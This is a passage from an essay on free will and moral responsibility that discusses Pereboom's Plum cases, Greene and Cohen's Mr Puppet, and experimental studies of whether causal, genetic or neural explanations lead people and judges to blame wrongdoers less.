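Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. He wants to kill White, approves of wanting it, and would have held back if given strong enough reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine what he does in all four cases.

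Dennett's distinction suggests a reply, since the neuroscientists control Plum and the past does not. But Pereboom asks us to replace them with a machine that formed by accident and has no aims. Nobody then controls Plum, and he still seems to have an excuse. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a way of deciding that someone imposes by pressing a button isn't Plum's own. That may deal with the first case, but in the second case Plum has reasoned the same way all his life.

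Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, runs the argument backwards, starting from the fourth case. There, Plum is an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world, and it is not obvious that he is blameless. If the cases are alike, it is not obvious in the first case either. Pereboom therefore can't win by intuition alone, but McKenna has to treat a man with a button in his brain as possibly blameworthy, which many people will find hard to accept.

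The cases are more convincing against deserved suffering than against every form of responsibility. Suppose the Plum of the second case learns about the programming and tells White's widow that he therefore owes her nothing, not even an apology. This claim seems wrong if he can understand what he did to her. It seems much less wrong for him to say that he doesn't deserve to suffer for it.

### Mr Puppet

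Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted in 2004 that neuroscience would change how people think about punishment. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, they imagine a murderer called Mr Puppet. A scientist testifies that he selected Mr Puppet's genes and arranged his upbringing to produce a criminal. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so the law would convict him, but he seems more like a pawn than a villain. Greene and Cohen argue that the only difference between him and other criminals is that somebody planned the forces that made him.

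Greene and Cohen agree with Morse that responsibility under current law depends on whether a defendant was rational, not on whether his act had causes, so they say neuroscience changes nothing there. But they think most people support punishment for its own sake because they imagine a mind separate from the brain that could have overruled it. Once scientists can show in detail how a brain produces a decision, Greene and Cohen expect this belief to fade, along with the wish to make criminals suffer. They would keep punishments that prevent further harm.

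Morse would call such a change of mind a widespread case of the fundamental psycholegal error. Experiments can test whether people will react this way. If they believe in a chooser outside the brain, the shrinking argument counts against that belief. But giving up the belief would not prove that nobody deserves punishment, because people can hold a view for a bad reason when a better one is available.

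### Answering for a theft and suffering for it

The shop's owner can ask the thief why he took the money, demand it back, expect an apology and refuse to employ him again. All of this makes sense if he understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons, even if his choice was caused. She should drop or soften her complaint if she learns that a man with a knife was threatening him. Pereboom accepts most of this. He thinks we may protest against wrongdoing, ask people to change and make amends, and restrain dangerous people, much as we quarantine people with infectious diseases.

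He denies that wrongdoers deserve to suffer simply because they knowingly did wrong, apart from any good their suffering might do. Separating explanation from responsibility does not settle that dispute. An excuse makes it unfair to punish someone, but it doesn't follow that everyone without an excuse deserves to suffer. Hart admitted that he did not know how to satisfy a critic who complained that Hart had shown only that a system with excuses is better than one without them, not that we are justified in punishing anyone at all.

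Compatibilists who believe in deserved suffering can point out that most people find it fitting for a cruel man to suffer some of what he inflicted. Sceptics answer that this feeling weakens when people think about Plum or about Robert Harris's childhood. Learning more about the causes of crime is unlikely to settle the dispute, since both sides already accept that every crime may be fully caused. If a judge adds a month to the thief's sentence to deter other shop assistants, criminologists can check whether longer sentences deter anyone. But a judge who adds the month only because he deserves it has to explain why acting on reasons he understood is enough to make his suffering good, even though he did not choose his character.

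## Do people treat a causal explanation as an excuse?

Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to make people less willing to punish for its own sake, a change Morse would call an error. Experiments can show how people reason about blame now, though not who is right. In a typical experiment, different groups read versions of a story about a wrongdoer that differ in one detail of the explanation for his behaviour, then judge how much he is to blame. If people thought of agency as whatever other causes leave unexplained, any cause should lead them to blame him less, and a stronger cause should reduce blame more.

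### Chemical imbalances and cruel parents

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents questionnaires containing stories about bad behaviour. Each story traced the behaviour either to the person's physiology, such as a chemical imbalance, or to experience, such as having abusive parents. The stories also differed in how common the behaviour was among people with that condition or history, and in whether the threat of punishment could deter them.

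Physiological causes excused people more than experiences did. Uniformity and deterrence made less difference, and deterrence mattered only when the cause was physiological. This fits poorly with the idea that people subtract causes and blame what remains. If nine in ten people with a condition steal, the condition leaves less for the thief to contribute than if three in ten do, whether it is a shortage of a brain chemical or a childhood full of beatings. But the participants cared more about the kind of cause. They were more likely to call physiologically caused behaviour "automatic", and less likely to think willpower and character had anything to do with it.

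People who treat a physiological cause as an excuse may be reading too much into the physiology. A chemical imbalance could make a man steal by making him want things more, in which case he would still steal on purpose. And cruel parents can affect what their son does as an adult only by changing his brain.

In 2007 Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran separated people's reaction to brain chemistry from their reaction to determinism. They asked American students about people whose decisions were completely caused by earlier events. In one version the causes were chemical reactions and neural processes, and in the other they were thoughts, desires and plans. Both versions were equally deterministic, but students who read the neural one were less willing to regard the people in it as free and responsible. Nahmias thinks many people take "his neurons caused it" to mean that his thoughts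 didn't. That doesn't follow if thoughts depend on neurons, as List and Menzies hold.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, studied manipulation by another person, a cause that most people do accept as an excuse. Participants blamed a manipulated person less, and the reduction was greatest when the manipulator bypassed the person's own mental states. A seizure also bypasses a person's mental states, so people may accept both excuses for the same reason.

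### French fries and a burning house

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. In Universe B, human decisions are the one exception. More than 90% of the students thought our universe is more like B.

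Nichols and Knobe then asked some of the students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said that Bill was fully responsible. The long story might have made people forget about determinism, so Nichols and Knobe also tried a one-sentence version, and half of the students still said that Bill was fully responsible.

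Nichols and Knobe think that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but depart from it when a crime upsets them. In a further test, 64% of students held a rapist in Universe A fully responsible, while 23% said the same of a man who cheated on his taxes, which fits their theory. But when Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined the results of many such studies in 2014, they found that emotion made little difference overall.

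The story about Bill also describes what he wants and how he plans to get it, so readers can see how his reasons lead to his actions. The general question leaves this out, and a student might imagine that events in Universe A control what people do regardless of what they want. Dylan Murray and Nahmias found that many people who deny responsibility in a determined world do think something like this. David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied that people first decide that nobody in such a world is free and then conclude that people's wishes there have no effect on what they do. Participants give both answers within a minute of each other, so it is hard to tell which judgment comes first.

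The students' preference for Universe B is some of the best evidence that people place choice in a gap. They had only two universes to choose from, but nearly all of them picked the one where decisions are not completely caused. This is the gap in causation that libertarians posit, though, and it need not shrink as scientists learn more.

### Predicting Jill's vote

Nahmias and colleagues (2005) told people about a supercomputer that works out, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank. He robs it, and 83% of participants thought he was to blame. Later experiments replaced the supercomputer with brain scans. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that most people did not think a technology for predicting every decision from earlier brain activity would rule out free will, although Sam Harris's account of ordinary beliefs implies that they would think so.

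Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that these participants had not really accepted the story. In the first of six online experiments, they analysed answers from 102 American adults. One group read that neuroscientists can predict every decision with complete accuracy and know Jill will vote for a candidate called Green before she knows it herself. The other group read that the neuroscientists made her vote for someone else. In the first group, 94% said Jill chose freely, compared with nobody in the second.

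But of those who called the predicted vote free, 69% thought that Jill could still have voted for another candidate after the brain activity used to predict her vote had occurred, and 84% thought that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. Rose and colleagues conclude that people read their own belief in undetermined choice into a story that ruled it out.

Participants may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had preferred another candidate, which is consistent with perfect prediction. Rose and colleagues addressed this possibility in their fifth experiment, where Jill pressed a button with her left hand. They asked participants whether they agreed that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. The average answer was 5.23 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

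Another of their results is harder to fit with their conclusion. In the third experiment, which also used the button, 97% said Jill chose freely, but only 24% of them thought she could have used her other hand once the brain activity had occurred. Most of the rest apparently believed she had no alternative by then and was free anyway, as a compatibilist would say. Yet 62% of those who called her free also said she could have changed her mind later, so many of them can't have had a consistent picture of what was happening.

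In the last experiment, which used van Inwagen's replay, participants judged how likely Jill was to use her right hand this time. When the scientists only predicted her choice, 69% gave odds other than 0% or 100%. Rose and colleagues take this as a sign of belief in undetermined choice. But 48% did so even when the scientists controlled her hand, so a good part of the response may be ordinary uncertainty about a strange question.

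### Thirteen months off a sentence

Judges have more practice than students at deciding what counts as an excuse. *The double-edged sword* (Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery, 2012) asked 181 American state trial judges to sentence a psychopath in a hypothetical case based on a real one. About half of them also read expert testimony that his psychopathy had a biological cause. The testimony reduced the average sentence from 13.93 years to 12.83, or about 8%. The share of judges who listed any mitigating factor rose from 29.7% to 47.8%, although most still listed aggravating ones.

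Tabb, Lebowitz and Appelbaum (2019), in *Behavioral Genetics and Attributions of Moral Responsibility*, point out that the two groups of judges nonetheless rated the man's moral and legal responsibility alike. They also describe a 2015 repetition with German judges that found nearly the opposite. The biological evidence led the German judges to consider him less legally responsible, but it did not affect the sentence or their ratings of his moral responsibility and free will. Several studies of the general public found that genetic explanations made no difference to punishment.

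A judge's sentence is a poor measure of blame, because the same evidence can both shorten and lengthen it. *Double edged sword* (Cheung and Heine, 2015) compared genetic with environmental explanations of crime in studies with 600 participants. People who read the genetic explanation thought that the criminal had less control over himself, which favoured a shorter sentence, but also that he was more likely to offend again, which favoured a longer one. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so anyone who looked only at the sentences would have concluded that the explanation had no effect.

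### Which acts do people put down to genes?

Tabb and colleagues report that genetic explanations do reduce blame for conditions such as obesity, anorexia and addiction, but suggest that people may be less willing to believe such explanations for wrongdoing. Lebowitz, Tabb and Appelbaum tested this in six studies, reported in *Asymmetrical genetic attributions for prosocial versus antisocial behavior* (2019). In the first, 251 American adults read about a boy who comes across bullying at school and a woman who finds a homeless man unconscious in a car park. Both characters behave well in one version and badly in the other. Participants rated the role of genes in this behaviour from 1 (none or very minor) to 7 (very major). The average rating was 3.15 for good behaviour and 2.29 for bad.

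In the third study, some participants read that a woman called Jane had genes that lead people to act as she did, and saw a picture of where the genes were. This greatly raised their ratings of genetic influence, but the ratings were still slightly lower when she had behaved badly than when she had behaved well. The last study compared violent crimes with rescues from violent crimes, and participants again saw less genetic influence in the crimes. PsyPost's *Why people think kindness is in your DNA but selfishness isn't* describes a further study by Lebowitz, in which the difference did not depend on whether the character was black or white, or a man or a woman.

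These participants' opinion of the act seems to have influenced how much they attributed it to genes. Someone subtracting causes fairly would first decide how much the genes had contributed and then blame the person for the rest. Lebowitz and colleagues suspect that people resist the genetic explanation because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. In their fourth study, ratings of responsibility accounted for a small part of the difference in how much participants attributed good and bad acts to genes. They call this evidence preliminary because they did not directly vary the wish to blame.

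*Free will, determinism, and intuitive judgments about the heritability of behavior* (Willoughby, 2019) surveyed 1,041 Americans online about the causes of 21 traits, and asked 301 of them about free will. Their average estimates of genetic influence had a correlation of 0.77 with published heritabilities across the twenty traits that had one. Belief in free will had no significant link with estimates for psychological traits such as personality and violent behaviour, but was associated with higher estimates for physical traits such as eye colour. If people shared Turkheimer's idea that free will is what neither genes nor family explain, those who believe most strongly in free will should see the least genetic influence on behaviour.

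People who believed in determinism gave somewhat higher genetic estimates for psychological traits, with correlations of about 0.2, so a few of them may think of genes and freedom as rivals. The survey is only a weak test of this because it asked people to divide each trait between genes and environment, and an environmental cause of violence, such as a bad neighbourhood, is not free will either.

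### Does the wish to punish create free will?

In *Free to punish*, Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) proposed that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. In the first of five studies, people who had just considered an immoral act reported a stronger belief in free will than people who had considered a neutral one. The second study linked this difference to a desire to punish. In another, students expressed more belief in free will when they thought someone had cheated. In her doctoral dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, Clark adds that people rated wicked historical figures as having had more freedom of choice than good ones. That difference probably does not reflect a careful estimate of how many causes had acted on each figure.

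Monroe and Ysidron (2019) repeated two of the experiments exactly and one closely. They found no consistent evidence that thinking about a bad act strengthens people's belief that humans in general have free will. But they confirmed that people attribute more free will to someone who acts immorally than to someone who does something neutral. FORRT's catalogue of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Free to punish*.

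Monroe and Ysidron also offered a different explanation, arguing that people see more free will in any departure from a norm, whether good, bad or merely strange. A guest who thanks her host reveals little about herself, because nearly everyone does that. A guest who pours soup over him has evidently decided to, and people can notice this without wanting to punish her. If this is right, people do use a kind of subtraction, since they attribute ordinary behaviour to social expectations and the rest to the person. This has the same fault as the sociologists' subtraction, because the polite guest also acted on purpose.

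Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, replied with 14 new studies and 4,014 participants. In eight of these studies, people rated the bad behaviour as departing no further from norms than the comparison behaviour, but still attributed more free will to it. So norms can't be the whole explanation. The wish to punish can't be either, because Clark, Shniderman and colleagues (2018), in *Are morally good actions ever free?*, found that people also see more free will in good acts than in neutral ones. The published version of the reply, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), describes the evidence for its theory as supportive "although not dispositive". That seems fair, because the effect on judgements of a particular wrongdoer is fairly secure, but the effect on belief in free will generally is much less so.

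Moral disagreement may also help explain why belief in free will differs with politics. *Political differences in free will belief are associated with differences in moralization* reports that conservatives believed in free will more than liberals did in a sample of 14,707 people. But when conservatives and liberals considered an action equally wrong, they attributed the same amount of free will to it.

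If wanting to blame someone can lead people to see more free will in what he did, then "he did it of his own free will" sometimes expresses a verdict the speaker had already reached. This fits the accounts of Barnes and the early Hart. It should still worry jurors, who may think they are inferring guilt from freedom when they see the defendant as free partly because they already blame him.

### What happens when people doubt free will

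Some philosophers fear that people would behave worse if they stopped believing in free will. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler seemed to confirm this. They had students read a passage and then solve problems on a computer. Because of a supposed fault, the computer would show the answers unless the students pressed the space bar. Those who had read a passage against free will cheated more. A 2015 replication found no such effect. *Many Labs 5* then tested whether clearer arguments and a better questionnaire would produce the effect, and they did not.

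Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The unpublished experiments matter because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it and strengthened their belief in determinism, but Genschow and colleagues found no evidence that this affected anything else, such as how people behaved. A short text changes such beliefs only a little, so we can't infer from these experiments what would happen in a society that had stopped believing in free will altogether.

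*Free will and punishment* (Shariff et al., 2014) reported four studies that gave early support to Greene and Cohen's prediction about punishment. People who believed less in free will were less supportive of making criminals suffer for its own sake, but no less supportive of punishment that has useful effects. Support for retribution also fell after people learned about the brain, either in the laboratory or on an undergraduate neuroscience course. However, students choose their own courses, so the neuroscience course may not have caused the drop, and the meta-analysis gives reason to doubt that the laboratory effects are reliable.

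People may not use their general opinions about free will when they judge someone. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *Not the free will worth looking for*, changed people's general beliefs about free will and found no effect on their moral judgements. Changing how capable a particular wrongdoer seemed of choosing had a strong effect. The uncle in the shop example could therefore become a convinced determinist and still blame his nephew as much as before, but he would probably relent if he heard that a man had threatened his nephew with a knife.

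### Witches and whales

Most people in these studies believe that human decisions are not completely caused, but they seldom rely on this belief when they judge someone. They excuse a wrongdoer because of a cause mainly when it seems to have overridden his own reasons. Nearly all of the participants were American students or people paid to fill in online surveys, so this may not be true everywhere.

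Even if everyone thought of agency as a gap in the causes of behaviour, agency might still exist without one. When people learned that whales were not fish, they concluded that they had been wrong about whales, not that there were none. But when people learned that nobody could cast spells, they concluded that there were no witches. Agency is like whales in this respect, because the thief wanted the money and took it for that reason, whatever his family believes about causation.

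Free will is a harder case. If free choices must be undetermined, just as witchcraft must involve magic, and every choice has determining causes, then nobody has free will. If people were only mistaken about how free will works, they can keep the idea and correct the mistake. Surveys can show which answer most people would give, but not whether someone whose choice was fully caused could deserve blame for it.
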